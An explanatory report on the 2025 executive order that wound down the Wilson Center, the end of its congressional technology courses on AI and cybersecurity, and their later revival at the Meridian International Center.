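# The 2025 Wilson Center shutdown and what became of its technology labs for congressional staff

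## What were the Wilson Center and its technology labs?

The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, usually called the Wilson Center, is a research institute in Washington, D.C. Congress chartered it in 1968 as the national memorial to President Woodrow Wilson. It hosted visiting scholars, ran research programs on world regions and global issues, and briefed people in government. From 2016, its Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) ran Tech Labs, free courses that taught congressional staff, and later executive branch staff, the basics of cybersecurity, artificial intelligence (AI) and related subjects. The courses stopped in the spring of 2025. An executive order in March required the Center to shrink to the minimum set by law, and in early April nearly all of its roughly 130 staff went on paid leave.

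### A memorial with a federal budget line

The charter, now part of Title 20 of the U.S. Code, places the Center within the Smithsonian Institution, the federal museum and research body, but gives it its own 17-member board of trustees. The president appoints ten members: nine from private life, who serve six-year terms, and one from within the federal government. The other seven serve because of the offices they hold: the secretaries of state, education, and health and human services, the chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities, the Librarian of Congress, the Archivist of the United States and the Secretary of the Smithsonian. Presidents also nominate six of those seven officials (the Smithsonian's regents choose its Secretary), so 16 of the 17 seats depend on a president's choice, although the Center calls itself "fiercely nonpartisan".

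The charter also lets the board raise private money, and the Center has long depended on it. Congress is usually said to supply about 30 percent of the budget, a figure that comes from an undated page on which the Wilson Center said it must raise 70 percent privately. More recent accounts point to a larger federal share. In fiscal year 2021 Congress appropriated $14.0 million, while the Center raised about $14 million in gifts tied to particular programs and nearly $3 million in unrestricted gifts, according to the Wilson Center's *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2023* (2022). Congress therefore supplied about 45 percent of that year's new money, not counting any endowment income.

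About a third of the Wilson Center's staff were federal employees, and the Center's trust fund paid the rest. The Center's *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) requested $14.1 million from Congress, including $10.3 million for the salaries and benefits of 57 federally funded positions. It also lists a general endowment of $20.4 million and smaller endowments for five regional programs, including the Kennan Institute, which studies Russia. It lists no endowment for STIP, the technology program, which had to rely on grants and whatever money the Center could spare from its general budget.

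### Why congressional staff look outside for technology teaching

Congress created its own technical advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. The office's analysts wrote some 750 studies for congressional committees before it closed in 1995, when Congress cut off its funding. The office mainly produced reports and did not run courses, so the Tech Labs were not a replacement for it, but its closure left staff with fewer places to take technical questions. A contributor to an Atlantic Council discussion of cybersecurity said the Wilson Center offered the labs because Congress had no consistent source of technology research or training.

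The evidence that policymakers lacked technical knowledge is stronger than the evidence that the labs helped. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a California philanthropy that funded the first lab, commissioned a review of its cybersecurity grants in the year the lab opened. Consultants confidentially interviewed more than 30 people in universities, government, industry and the press for the review, *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016). Interviewees commonly said that the people making cyber policy lacked the technical knowledge to weigh the tradeoffs. Former policymakers added that they had almost no time to read outside papers and that they phoned somebody they already trusted when they needed expertise.

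All of that favors a small course that meets in person over more policy briefs. But nearly all the interviewees thought it easier, cheaper and more effective to teach policy to technologists than to teach technology to policy people, as such a course does. Many wanted fellowships that would put engineers inside government, and some thought a fellowship had to last at least 18 months to be useful.

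The labs tried the opposite approach, which looks more reasonable if the aim is modest. A legislative aide does not have to write code to notice that a bill rests on a misunderstanding, or to know whom to call about it.

### What STIP did

STIP studied how new technologies affect relations between countries and tried to explain the technologies to people without a technical background. For 2024 and 2025, the Wilson Center gave it seven subjects: AI, national security in an age of commercial spaceflight, open-source technology and open science, digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, the semiconductor industry, disinformation, and quantum information science. The Wilson Center's *Science and Technology Innovation Program* page also lists cybersecurity, 5G networks, and citizen science, in which members of the public help collect or analyze research data.

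A small team covered all of this. The page lists seven staff members, several of them already marked as former. Kellee Wicker directed the program. The Wilson Center hired her from NewDEAL, a nonprofit that supports moderate state and local politicians. Sophie Goguichvili, a program associate, answered inquiries about the AI courses. The outside fellows included Coda Media editor Natalia Antelava, Venezuelan politician Leopoldo López, and Falan Yinug, who directs economic strategy at the chipmaker Qualcomm.

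The program published policy papers, short explanatory articles, recorded talks and blog series. Its games may have been its best-known product. By the Center's count, the Serious Games Initiative had engaged more than four million people worldwide with educational games about policy. STIP planned new games on neural networks, disinformation and bias in AI systems.

In one blog series on AI, writers from the Global South wrote about how their countries develop and use the technology. Other work grew out of a public "red teaming" event at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention held in August 2023, where volunteers attacked AI models to find their flaws. STIP took part, together with the White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Center planned publications arguing that red teaming makes AI systems safer and more secure, that security depends on having testers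 of varied backgrounds, and that recruiting such people would also help meet the demand for technology workers.

The labs were for congressional aides, but STIP also briefed members of Congress directly, one at a time or in short group sessions. It ran an "AI Primer" series with the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members interested in AI.

### How the Tech Labs worked

The first lab, on cybersecurity, opened in January 2016 and had a waiting list by the end of the month, according to *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber* (2016) in the federal technology publication FCW. Jane Harman, a former California congresswoman who then led the Center, had proposed it after a similar course on foreign policy proved popular on Capitol Hill. Meg King, whom the Wilson Center's *Program Staff* page credits as the founder of the Tech Labs, ran the lab and later directed STIP. She told FCW that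 people found cybersecurity scary because it was technology, and that the lab was meant to remove that fear.

Private foundations paid to set the labs up. The Hewlett Foundation gave $400,000 over two years to create the cybersecurity course (Hewlett Foundation, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars*, 2015) and another $305,000 to continue it (Hewlett Foundation, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars*, 2018).

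A different funder, Open Philanthropy, backed the AI course. It first paid $291,214 for a pilot, then recommended a two-year grant in January 2022. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* (2022) lists that grant at $2,011,251, while Open Philanthropy's own page lists $2,023,322. The stated goal was to give policymakers more access to technical AI expertise, and Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

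Each lab taught its classes through a series of weekly seminars, usually six, led by technologists and scholars from companies, government and nonprofits. The Wilson Center invited mid- to senior-level staff to apply and also took "exceptional rising leaders" who worked for other US policymakers. Applicants had to work for the US government, and the Center looked for people who understood the legislative process and hoped for a career in national security policy.

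There was no fee, but places were limited. The Wilson Center's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Lab FAQ* says the Center planned to accept no more than 25 people per session and strongly preferred applicants who worked on Capitol Hill. Staff who did not yet work on AI but hoped to could also apply, with an optional letter from their member of Congress or a supervisor.

Anyone who attended at least five of the six sessions joined an alumni network and was invited to master classes, private briefings, study trips and roundtables. The network may have mattered as much as the seminars. If policymakers get their outside advice by calling people they know, then the course was useful for giving an aide two dozen classmates and several experts to call, even if the aide forgot the technical material.

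#### The AI Lab

The AI Lab ran as two separate series, one for Congress and one for the executive branch. Classes met on Fridays from two to four in the afternoon, which makes twelve hours of teaching in all. The autumn 2022 series for executive branch staff took place entirely online, as the invitation, the Wilson Center's *Executive Branch AI Lab* (2022), shows; by 2024 the Center was moving sessions back into the room. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* page for that year lists these weekly topics:

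1. AI 101, the introduction
2. Bias, transparency and fairness in AI systems
3. A hands-on workshop in data science and machine learning
4. National security, AI and innovation
5. China and AI
6. AI 102, on applications and use cases

The course began with the basics: what machine learning is (a method in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote), how neural networks (the layered mathematical models behind most current AI) work, and who the main players are. In the workshop, participants used computers to work through some of these problems themselves. A third of the sessions dealt with national security and China, which fits the kind of career the Center wanted applicants to have in mind.

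None of the six session titles mentions the safety of advanced AI, the concern under which Open Philanthropy had filed its grant, though speakers may well have raised it. Only the Advanced AI Lab, which the Center piloted in 2024 and limited to people who had taken the basic course, had a session devoted to it. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* schedule for 2024 lists a congressional series from late June to late August and an executive branch series from early September to mid-October, each with four sessions in person and two on Zoom.

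A later application form from the Wilson Center offered six advanced sessions, all of them in person:

- Frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models
- AI safety and security
- Deepfakes, disinformation and democracy
- AI and cybersecurity
- AI and scientific discovery
- AI and open source

The basic lab explained what AI is and where it matters to government. The advanced lab covered questions that legislators were already debating, such as whether developers should release their models openly. It was also more selective. The Center gave priority to applicants who could commit to every session and warned that it would probably not take several people from one office. That spread the places across Congress, but it left most offices with at most one trained person, who might change jobs.

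#### Cybersecurity and digital assets

The older cybersecurity course covered how networks work and what defends them, who attacks them and with what tools, and which sectors should prevent or respond to an attack. In a weekly tabletop exercise, participants split into groups and acted out a scenario written to highlight the legislative branch's role, according to the Wilson Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab* page.

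Some of the teaching took place far from Washington. In August 2017 twelve participants spent two days in Seattle meeting with Boeing, Microsoft, Amazon and University of Washington professors, according to the Jackson School's *48-hour cybersecurity bootcamp at UW* (2017). Trips like this let aides meet engineers, but they also gave companies access to aides. That access deserves some caution, since more than half of those who discussed corporate influence on cyber policy in the 2016 interviews for the Hewlett Foundation thought it did more harm than good.

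The Digital Assets Lab was shorter, with five sessions, and participants had to attend four to join the alumni network. The Wilson Center's *Digital Assets Lab* page lists subjects including the workings of blockchains (the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions), digital currencies issued by central banks, stablecoins, protection against criminals, and regulation.

### Reach and effect

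In its March 2024 budget request, the Wilson Center counted more than 1,000 lab alumni. If the cap of 25 per class held throughout, the labs ran at least 40 classes in about eight years, or roughly five a year, a steady output for such a small team. These figures don't show whether aides understood more after twelve hours of seminars, or whether any bill or hearing improved as a result. No published evaluation of the labs appears to have tested what participants learned or tracked what they did next.

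The closest evaluation is Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which reviewed Hewlett's entire ten-year cyber program. The evaluators interviewed foundation staff, grantees, consultants and other funders, many of whom had reason to think well of the program. The interviewees agreed that decision-makers had clearer information about cyber issues available to them, but had mixed views on whether policymakers understood the issues better as a result. These findings bear only loosely on the labs, since Hewlett's two grants for the Wilson Center course amounted to less than half of one percent of the $163.6 million the program spent.

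## What did the executive order require, and how was the Center wound down?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14238 on Friday, March 14, 2025. Some accounts give the date as March 15, but the official text, the Federal Register's *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), carries the earlier one. The order covers seven bodies:

- the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which mediates disputes between employers and unions
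- the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America
- the Wilson Center
- the Institute of Museum and Library Services
- the US Interagency Council on Homelessness
- the Community Development Financial Institutions Fund
- the Minority Business Development Agency

Each entity named in the order had to eliminate, as far as the law allowed, its "non-statutory components and functions", meaning those that no act of Congress had called for, such as STIP. Each also had to cut the work that Congress had called for, and the staff who did it, to "the minimum presence and function required by law". The order therefore did not abolish the Wilson Center, which would have taken an act of Congress, but it did not specify how little of the Center could legally remain.

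The head of each body had seven days, until March 21, to send the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a report confirming full compliance and explaining which parts of the body the law required, and to what extent. Seven days was very little time to shrink an institution of 130 people, and the Center still had nearly all its staff when the deadline passed.

The order also required OMB to reject funding requests that conflicted with it, except for money a body needed to close. The administration's next budget accordingly requested no money for the Center. Congress still provided some, but OMB blocked most uses of it until the Center submitted a spending plan listing its fellowships and programs, as OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses, Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars* shows.

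Trump had already tried to end the Center's federal funding in his first budget proposal, in March 2017, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recommended. Congress rejected the cut. The yearly appropriation later rose from $10.5 million to $15 million, according to the National Humanities Alliance's *FY26 Funding Chart* (2026). Unlike the 2017 proposal, the 2025 order took effect without a congressional vote.

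### Three weeks in March and April

On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump announced on social media that he had fired Brian Hook, his former Iran envoy, from the Center's board. More firings followed in the weeks before the shutdown, according to a person who spoke to The New York Times for *Workers at Wilson Center Put on Leave as Trump Seeks Shutdown* (2025).

On March 31, four members of DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then led, entered the Center's offices and began taking over its systems. Mark Green, the Center's president, resigned the next day. He was a former Republican congressman who had run the US Agency for International Development in Trump's first term.

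Accounts differ on why Green left. One of the newspaper's sources said he had learned that week that he would lose his job if he didn't resign. A White House official said Green had "resigned voluntarily", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*. Both accounts can be true if "voluntarily" means only that Green signed the resignation letter himself. Natasha Jacome, his senior adviser, succeeded him.

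On Thursday, April 3, about 130 employees were put on leave. They were told not to return after that day, and they lost access to their work email. Dozens carried their belongings out of the Ronald Reagan Building that afternoon. The employees on leave would stay on the payroll for the time being, but The New York Times reported that they would soon be dismissed, as had happened at other institutions DOGE had dismantled.

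In practice, the leave order applied equally to the federal employees and to the larger group the Center paid from its trust fund, which held its private money.

The Center also had more than 50 fellows, mostly academics and journalists working on books. Two had come through a program for scholars whose work puts them in danger at home. On April 3, the fellows still expected to be paid until their fellowships ended, although those from abroad expected to lose their visas. A week later, Bravender (2025) reported in *Inside Trump’s takedown of a prominent DC think tank* that fellows had received termination notices. The article also described one of the events that did not take place, a discussion of wildlife trafficking in Latin America planned for the day of the leave order.

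On Monday, April 7, the Wilson Center (2025) told "Members and Friends" by email that it was ending its planned programs and activities to comply with the order and would keep only "a few fellowships". The email is undated, but Bravender (2025) reported on it the same day in *Trump-targeted DC think tank cancels programs*.

#### From leave to dismissal

The dismissals are harder to date than the leave order. The best evidence concerns one employee, Christian Ostermann, who directed the History and Public Policy Program. Kramer (2025), in *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center*, describes the notice he received from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. It immediately put him on three months of paid leave, with dismissal to follow, and gave no explanation. If other employees received the same terms in early April, their jobs ended in early July,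 but no news outlet appears to have reported the date.

By September the Wilson Center had no federal employees left. Its *Contingency Plans for Lapse in Appropriation* (2025), which sets out what the Center would do if Congress failed to pass a budget, lists eight employees, all paid from trust funds.

The same plan refers to payroll for "DRP staff". The initials probably stand for the deferred resignation program, under which federal workers agreed to resign and continued to be paid for some months. If so, some of the Center's staff resigned rather than being fired, and a count of "about 130 fired" would be too high.

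### What happened to the private money

Most of the Center's income did not come from Congress, so closing its programs, unlike closing an ordinary agency's, meant deciding what to do with private donations. A single anonymous source familiar with the Center told The New York Times that the donations would go back to the donors, but no public accounting shows how much the Center returned or to whom. The newspaper could not determine what would happen to the endowment.

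In September 2022, the Wilson Center had net assets of $78.5 million, of which donors had restricted $59.7 million to particular purposes or periods. These restrictions help explain why returning gifts would come up. If a foundation has paid for a course that no longer exists, the Center can't simply spend the money on rent or salaries. It has to return the gift, agree on a new purpose with the donor, or leave the money unspent.

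The Center kept some of its private money. The September plan describes it as continuing its mission with trust funds, which were paying all eight remaining employees. But a large piece of the private money left in November 2025, when the Kennan Institute, the Center's Russia program, became an independent nonprofit. The institute took what remained of its endowment, along with its books and papers. These included the diplomat George Kennan's personal library; scholars had worried in April about what would happen to the library.

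STIP, with no endowment to take along, could not have left in the same way.

### Does the charter mandate five posts?

On the day of the leave order, The New York Times reported that only five people would remain: a president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. It said the Center's charter mandates those positions, and other outlets repeated the claim. The legal defense of the wind-down depends entirely on the idea of a statutory minimum. If the law sets that minimum at five, the administration did only what the order required.

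However, the Center's charter, the Woodrow Wilson Memorial Act of 1968 (Public Law 90-637) with a few later amendments, contains no such list. The table sorts the charter's main provisions, as they stand in the U.S. Code, by whether they require or only permit the board of trustees to act.

| Subject | What the board must do | What the board may do |
|---|---|---|
| The Center | Maintain and administer the Center and its site | Use "all necessary and proper powers" to do so |
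| Staff | No number given | Appoint a director and whatever other officers the Center needs |
| Fellows | Select one Hubert H. Humphrey Fellow each year and publish the fellow's lecture | Appoint other scholars from the US and abroad, and pay them |
| Private money | Deposit gifts with the Smithsonian and respect donors' restrictions | Seek and accept gifts, and spend them for the Center's purposes |
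| Outside partners | Nothing | Take grants from, and sign contracts with, public and private bodies |

The figure of a president and two federal employees most likely comes from a hiring clause that lets the board appoint "the director and two other officers" without following the usual civil service rules on recruitment and pay. The clause exempts up to three people from those rules, but it does not require the board to fill three posts or stop it from hiring a fourth person under the ordinary rules.

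The two fellows are harder to explain, because the charter requires only one. Congress created that fellowship and named it after former vice president Hubert Humphrey. Each year, the U.S. Code requires the board to choose a "distinguished scholar, statesman, or cultural figure", who serves for up to a year and gives a public lecture. The fellow's pay comes from the income of a separate trust fund.

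Read most literally, the act sets a minimum lower than five: a board, one fellow, and enough staff to look after the place and keep accounts for the auditors. A broader reading starts from the purpose Congress stated in 1968. Congress wanted "a living institution" that would strengthen the relation between scholarship and public affairs, and it called this a center for scholars, in the plural. On that reading, a handful of people in a mostly empty office might not satisfy the act. Still, a statement of purpose is weak ground for requiring a particular headcount, and Congress left the numbers to the board.

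The Center's later staffing also counts against the figure of five. By September 2025 it had eight people on trust funds and no federal employees, so the two supposedly mandatory federal posts were either vacant or had never been mandatory. *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* (Bravender, 2025) quotes a video from that month in which Jacome still described the Center as "reduced" to its statutory minimum. The five posts look like a staffing decision that somebody justified by pointing to the charter. The report due to OMB in March would be the natural place to look for the reasoning.

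#### Privately funded programs

The charter does not limit privately funded work that serves the Center's purposes, so the Tech Labs were plainly lawful. They were also optional, since no act of Congress mentions them.

The executive order applied to the Center's "non-statutory" functions, meaning everything the law did not require, and made no exception for those that cost the Treasury little or nothing. The Center therefore ended its donor-funded courses, although its charter did not force it to do so.

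#### Who had the power to decide

Under the charter, the trustees appoint the director and decide how to spend unrestricted gifts. The charter contains no rule on whether a president may remove trustees before their terms end.

The firings may have left the board unable to act. A quorum is a majority of the members, or nine if all 17 seats count. If the White House had removed every trustee from private life, at most eight members would have remained. It is not clear how many it had removed by April. None of the press accounts describes a board vote on Jacome's appointment, the leave order or the return of gifts. A later list from the Wilson Center names six trustees from private life, out of a possible nine.

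### The case for the cut, and the legal objections

When Trump signed the order, the White House presented it as part of a drive to end "ineffective government programs that empower government without achieving measurable results" (Bravender, 2025, *Trump orders cuts to DC think tank*). After the leave order, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, that Trump had a mandate to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse, and that reducing "useless agencies like the Wilson Center" was part of using taxpayers' money better.

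The point about measurable results has some merit, at least for the Tech Labs, which nobody seems to have evaluated. But the White House offered no measurements either. A lack of evidence that a program works is a reason to evaluate it, and perhaps to stop paying for it if the evaluation goes badly, but it doesn't show that the program is useless.

The argument about taxpayers' money is stronger for some parts of the Center than for others. Congress was providing $15 million a year, and the government housed the Center rent-free under a lease that runs on those terms until August 2028. Ending federally funded salaries saved public money, but closing a foundation-funded course saved very little beyond the course's share of office and administrative costs.

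Legal critics instead questioned who had the authority to decide, since Congress had created these bodies and was still funding them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, noted that Trump signed the order on the same day that Congress enacted full-year funding for the Institute of Museum and Library Services. It called the steps taken against the library agency and two other cultural agencies "potentially unlawful". It was not writing about the Wilson Center, but the Wilson Center was in a similar position, with $15 million in the same year's appropriations.

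The administration's best defense is that the order requires agencies to cut only as far as the law permits. That makes the text hard to challenge on its face, so the dispute is about what officials did under it. For the Wilson Center, this defense works fairly well against the claim that the charter required more staff, because the charter sets no number. It is weaker against the complaint that Congress had funded a year of activity and the Center stopped most of it halfway through. It also does not explain why OMB and DOGE, rather than the trustees, should decide what happens to privately funded programs.

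### No lawsuit over the Wilson Center

No court has ruled on the Wilson Center's shutdown, because nobody appears to have sued over it. The American Library Association and a public employees' union challenged the same order in federal court in Washington on April 7, but their case concerns only the Institute of Museum and Library Services (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Library Association v. Sonderling*).

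A group of states brought another challenge, which reached the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, in New England. The question is whether a president can dismantle agencies that Congress created and funded, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's page *Rhode Island v. Trump*, last updated in August 2026. The appeal covers the mediation service, the homelessness council and the minority business agency. A win for the states would help anyone arguing that the Wilson Center's wind-down was illegal, but it would not reopen the Center's programs or bind the courts in Washington, where the Center is.

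A fight over the Center's closure might have resembled the one over the United States Institute of Peace, another Washington research body that Congress created. An earlier order, from February 2025, targeted the institute. Government agents, including DOGE staff, entered its headquarters on March 17 and expelled its leaders. The institute and five of its board members sued the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*.

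The Wilson Center was unlikely to sue on its own behalf, because its president had resigned two days before the leave order and his successor carried out the reduction. The states in the First Circuit case could point to services their residents relied on. The Center mostly served scholars and people in government, who would have found that kind of harm harder to show. Its dismissed trustees and employees might have had a better claim, but none is known to have brought one.

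## What happened to STIP's labs, people and publications?

The Tech Labs stopped partway through a course in April 2025. They resumed six months later at the Meridian International Center, another Washington institution, where STIP's former director now works. STIP itself has not come back. Its web pages are still online, but nobody seems to have added to them since the shutdown. The Wilson Center restarted a course for congressional staff in 2026, but it is about foreign policy.

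### The courses that stopped

The leave order came one day before the third of the Advanced AI Lab's six sessions, scheduled for Friday, April 4. The Wilson Center had also announced two more AI courses for 2025.

| Course | Scheduled sessions | Application period | Sessions due after the leave order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Lab | Six Fridays, March 21 to May 2 | January 31 to March 7 | 4 |
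| Congressional AI Lab | Six Fridays, May 16 to July 11 | March 31 to May 2 | 6 |
| Executive Branch AI Lab | Six Fridays, July 25 to September 5 | June 9 to July 3 | 6 |

If the March classes took place and followed the published order of topics, the advanced group covered frontier AI development and AI safety but missed open source, scientific discovery, cybersecurity and deepfakes. Applications for the congressional course opened on March 31, the day DOGE's team entered the Center's offices.

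At most about 75 people lost some or all of a course, assuming all three courses had the 25-person cap that the Wilson Center set for its basic AI Lab. For the advanced course, the Center said only that places were limited. The true number may well be lower, since classes don't always fill. Only the congressional course, with about 25 places, was reserved for Capitol Hill.

Seventy-five is small compared with the more than 1,200 government staffers who had taken a lab since 2016, by the Center's count. But the three courses, which totaled 16 sessions and 32 hours, were all the AI teaching the Center had announced for the rest of the year.

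There is no sign that anyone held these sessions elsewhere. The last was scheduled for September 5, more than a month before Meridian announced that the labs had joined its programs. The Center never took the calendar down, and in late November 2026 its website still had an "Apply now" notice for the congressional course that was due to end in July 2025.

### The move to Meridian

Meridian, a nonpartisan center for diplomacy, named STIP's director, Kellee Wicker, as its vice president for technology, innovation and space. The announcement is undated. On October 14, 2025, she opened a reception at which Meridian "officially" welcomed the Tech Labs to its programming.

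The co-host was SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on how AI policy affects U.S. communities. Wicker sits on its board, according to Meridian's *Kellee Wicker* page. One of the guests representing SeedAI was Elizabeth Newbury, who used to direct STIP's Serious Games Initiative.

Meridian treats the labs as the same program in a new place. It kept the name, the six-week format and the 2016 founding date, and counts earlier participants as its alumni. Neither institution seems to have explained publicly how the transfer happened, who owns the course materials or who now pays for the teaching. The most likely explanation is that the labs moved with Wicker, since they reappeared in the department she runs, but this is an inference.

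By late 2026 Meridian was offering four free courses: the AI Lab, the Advanced AI Lab, the Cybersecurity Lab and a new Diplomatic AI Lab. The Digital Assets Lab was not among them.

Meridian's earliest class with a public date appears to be an AI Lab scheduled for six Monday mornings from June 22 to August 3, 2026. The sessions were to last two and a half hours each, for a total of 15 hours, three more than at the Wilson Center. The topics were much the same, including national security and Chinese AI development, but Meridian added compute infrastructure, the chips and data centers that AI runs on.

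An Advanced AI Lab was due to follow on six Friday afternoons from September 25 to November 6. Meridian no longer required applicants to have taken the basic course and also accepted people who could show AI training from elsewhere, which helps those who learned the basics during the gap.

The Diplomatic AI Lab is a two-day pilot on AI fundamentals and AI safety for mid- and senior-level diplomats. Meridian offered a few travel stipends to people based outside Washington. Meridian says the Tech Labs are meant to help staff understand AI and put it in a policy context, and that they do not train people to use AI tools.

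#### What changed for congressional staff

Congressional aides can apply to Meridian's labs, but they may no longer have classes reserved for them. The Wilson Center ran separate series for Congress and the executive branch because, it said, the two had "different learning needs and perspectives". Meridian announced dates for two courses for US officials, both open to government staff in general, and does not appear to have announced any for a course reserved for Congress.

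Mixed classes let an aide who drafts a bill on AI meet the officials who would carry it out, but they also make aides compete for places with staff from the far larger executive branch. Meridian has not published a breakdown of its classes. The captions to its reception photographs name guests from the FBI, the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and several other agencies, and nobody from a congressional office, though this is weak evidence of who takes the classes.

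Meridian claims 1,500 alumni, about 300 more than the Wilson Center claimed in early 2025. At 25 people per class, that increase would take 12 full classes, which is a lot for a program that restarted in October 2025. Meridian may have run larger classes, or the two institutions may count and round differently, so the alumni figures don't show how much teaching Meridian has done.

#### The rest of STIP's staff

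Little public information exists about what most of Wicker's colleagues did next. The Wilson Center's *Program Staff & Scholars* page labels five of its seven people "Former", including Newbury. The other two are Sophie Goguichvili and Wicker, whom the page still listed as director about a year after she joined Meridian. The Wilson Center's *Kellee Wicker* profile also gives her title as director in its heading, but its first line reads that she "served as" director.

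These labels therefore can't show who lost a job in 2025. Some of the five may have left earlier for ordinary reasons, and people without a label didn't necessarily stay. It is unclear where staff other than Wicker and Newbury went.

### Two programs that left whole

The labs were one part of STIP. Two other Wilson Center programs moved elsewhere largely intact, and both had their own backers.

A multi-year commitment from the Wahba Foundation, announced in February 2023 (Wilson Center, 2023), established the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition. Sadek Wahba, an economist, chaired its steering committee, and former congressman Mark Kennedy directed it. In September 2025 it relaunched at New York University's Development Research Institute as the Wahba Initiative, with Kennedy still in charge. In *Strategic Competition at NYU*, Kennedy (2025) wrote that Wahba's "commitment makes this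 work possible".

Some of the Wilson Center's work on technology policy continues there. One of the initiative's four themes is digital competition, which covers AI, cloud computing, 5G and technical standards. The NYU Development Research Institute also carries the initiative's comments to the government on a program to promote American AI exports.

The Kennan Institute took longer to leave. It held a launch week in mid-November 2025, and on November 18 the Kennan Institute (2025) announced the first article on its blog, *The Russia File*. The independent institute's founding director is the historian Michael Kimmage, whom the Wilson Center had appointed to run the institute in January 2025, according to the Eurasia Foundation's *Michael Kimmage* page.

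Besides the endowment it took with it, the Kennan Institute already had much of what an independent organization needs. In 2024 the Wilson Center listed an advisory council and outside funders for it, including the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation. Carnegie kept funding the institute after the separation, but Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Kennan Institute* (2026) describes an 18-month grant from March 2026 as "a final grant for core support", so that money should run out around September 2027.

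The record only partly supports the conclusion that funding determined which programs survived. Kennedy credits his donor directly, and Kennan's endowment and Carnegie grant are documented. But the Tech Labs had no endowment, and they reappeared in October, a month before Kennan did.

In all three cases the director carried on, and Kennedy, Kimmage and Wicker each run at the new home what they ran at the old one. Money seems to have mattered more for how much of a program could move. Kennan kept its name, blog and library. Of STIP's work, only the labs have clearly moved, and there is no sign of a new home for its research on space, citizen science or 5G. A course is also easier to move than a research program, because it needs a room, a list of speakers and somebody who knows whom to invite. No one involved seems to have publicly explained why the labs moved and the rest did not.

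### Articles and games

The Wilson Center's website was still online in November 2026. Its *Staff Team* page had a search box covering more than 27,000 items and a menu headed "Explore the Archive", which linked to the Digital Archive, where the Center keeps its translated Cold War documents. The political scientist Paul Staniland, who particularly valued those documents, had expected in April 2025 that the Center's publications would go offline, as the US Institute of Peace's had when its website came down. In *USIP, the Wilson Center, and the Politics of Wrecking*, Staniland (2025) assumed that the Center would "archive or delete the website".

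STIP's main page is still up too. The three newest items listed there, all without dates, are "Spying on Poachers", an article on a cryptocurrency theft, and a 25-minute recording about an executive order on cryptocurrency. The same three were at the top of the list in April 2026, when the page was a year out of date.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains how North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. They compromised a developer at the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, then altered what Bybit's employees saw on their screens, so the employees approved sending the money to the hackers. The article cites a statement from March 20, so STIP finished it after that date, probably in the two weeks before the leave order.

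The full text was still openly available in January 2026. One of its recommendations is cryptocurrency training for staff at agencies that fight financial crime. Cryptocurrency is also the subject of the only lab that Meridian has not listed.

STIP's pages are still online, which preserves its work but misleads people who find it through a search. The main page describes the program in the present tense, without mentioning that it has closed, and introduces a director who has left. It also links to projects such as Across Karman, on space systems, and the blog series on AI in the Global South.

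The games need more upkeep than the articles because browser changes may stop them from working. The Center's staff page lists two people from the Serious Games Initiative, Newbury and a program coordinator, and marks both as former. The Center does not appear to have said who maintains the games now.

### What the Wilson Center restarted

The Wilson Center began to rebuild on a much smaller scale within months of the shutdown. In an undated plan, it named four research areas: strategic competition, economic statecraft, emerging technology and regional scholarship. It also promised a new fellowship program, partnerships with other institutions, and "renewed Congressional education programs", all "within our statutory mandate".

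Fellows were the first to return. On September 15, 2025, the Center announced that two retired diplomats, David Hale and Philip Reeker, had rejoined as distinguished fellows (Bravender, 2025, *Think tank brings back fellows after Trump cuts*). Four more followed, and the Center then opened a competition for research fellows, who would receive a monthly stipend from June 2026 to May 2027.

A later round added eight distinguished and visiting fellows, including Michael Frank, whom the Wilson Center describes as an expert on the geopolitics of AI, and Nina Armagno, a retired Space Force general. That brings the total to 14 named fellows, not counting the research fellows. The center used to advertise 150 resident scholars a year.

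The same announcement quotes David Mansdoerfer as acting chair of the board, so the trustees had a leader again. Natasha Jacome is still the Center's president.

Technology is one of the new priorities, now called "technology and innovation". The Wilson Center says its fellows study where innovation meets national security, including AI and cyber threats, and its recent articles include one on whether China is winning the robotics race. The Center is therefore publishing on technology again, but through individual fellows, whereas STIP had a standing team that also taught.

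#### The Congressional Fellowship Program

The Wilson Center did resume teaching in early 2026, when it relaunched the Congressional Fellowship Program, formerly called the Foreign Policy Fellowship Program. The new name and the format make it easier to mistake for a successor to the Tech Labs. Mid- to senior-level staff attend six sessions, and those who complete at least five get a certificate and join an alumni network with private briefings and study trips.

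The subject, however, is foreign policy. The Center promises sessions on "key geopolitical issues" with foreign policy thinkers and practitioners, and it seeks applicants who want a career shaping US foreign policy. Neither of the 2026 announcements mentions AI or cybersecurity, though AI may well come up given the Center's priorities.

The spring session ran from March to May with 29 fellows from members' offices and committees. The Wilson Center says they included "appropriators and authorizers", which may mean staff from the committees that write the Center's budget and oversee its work. The Center also says it draws equal numbers from Democratic and Republican offices, though 29 can't be split evenly. It scheduled a second session for September and October.

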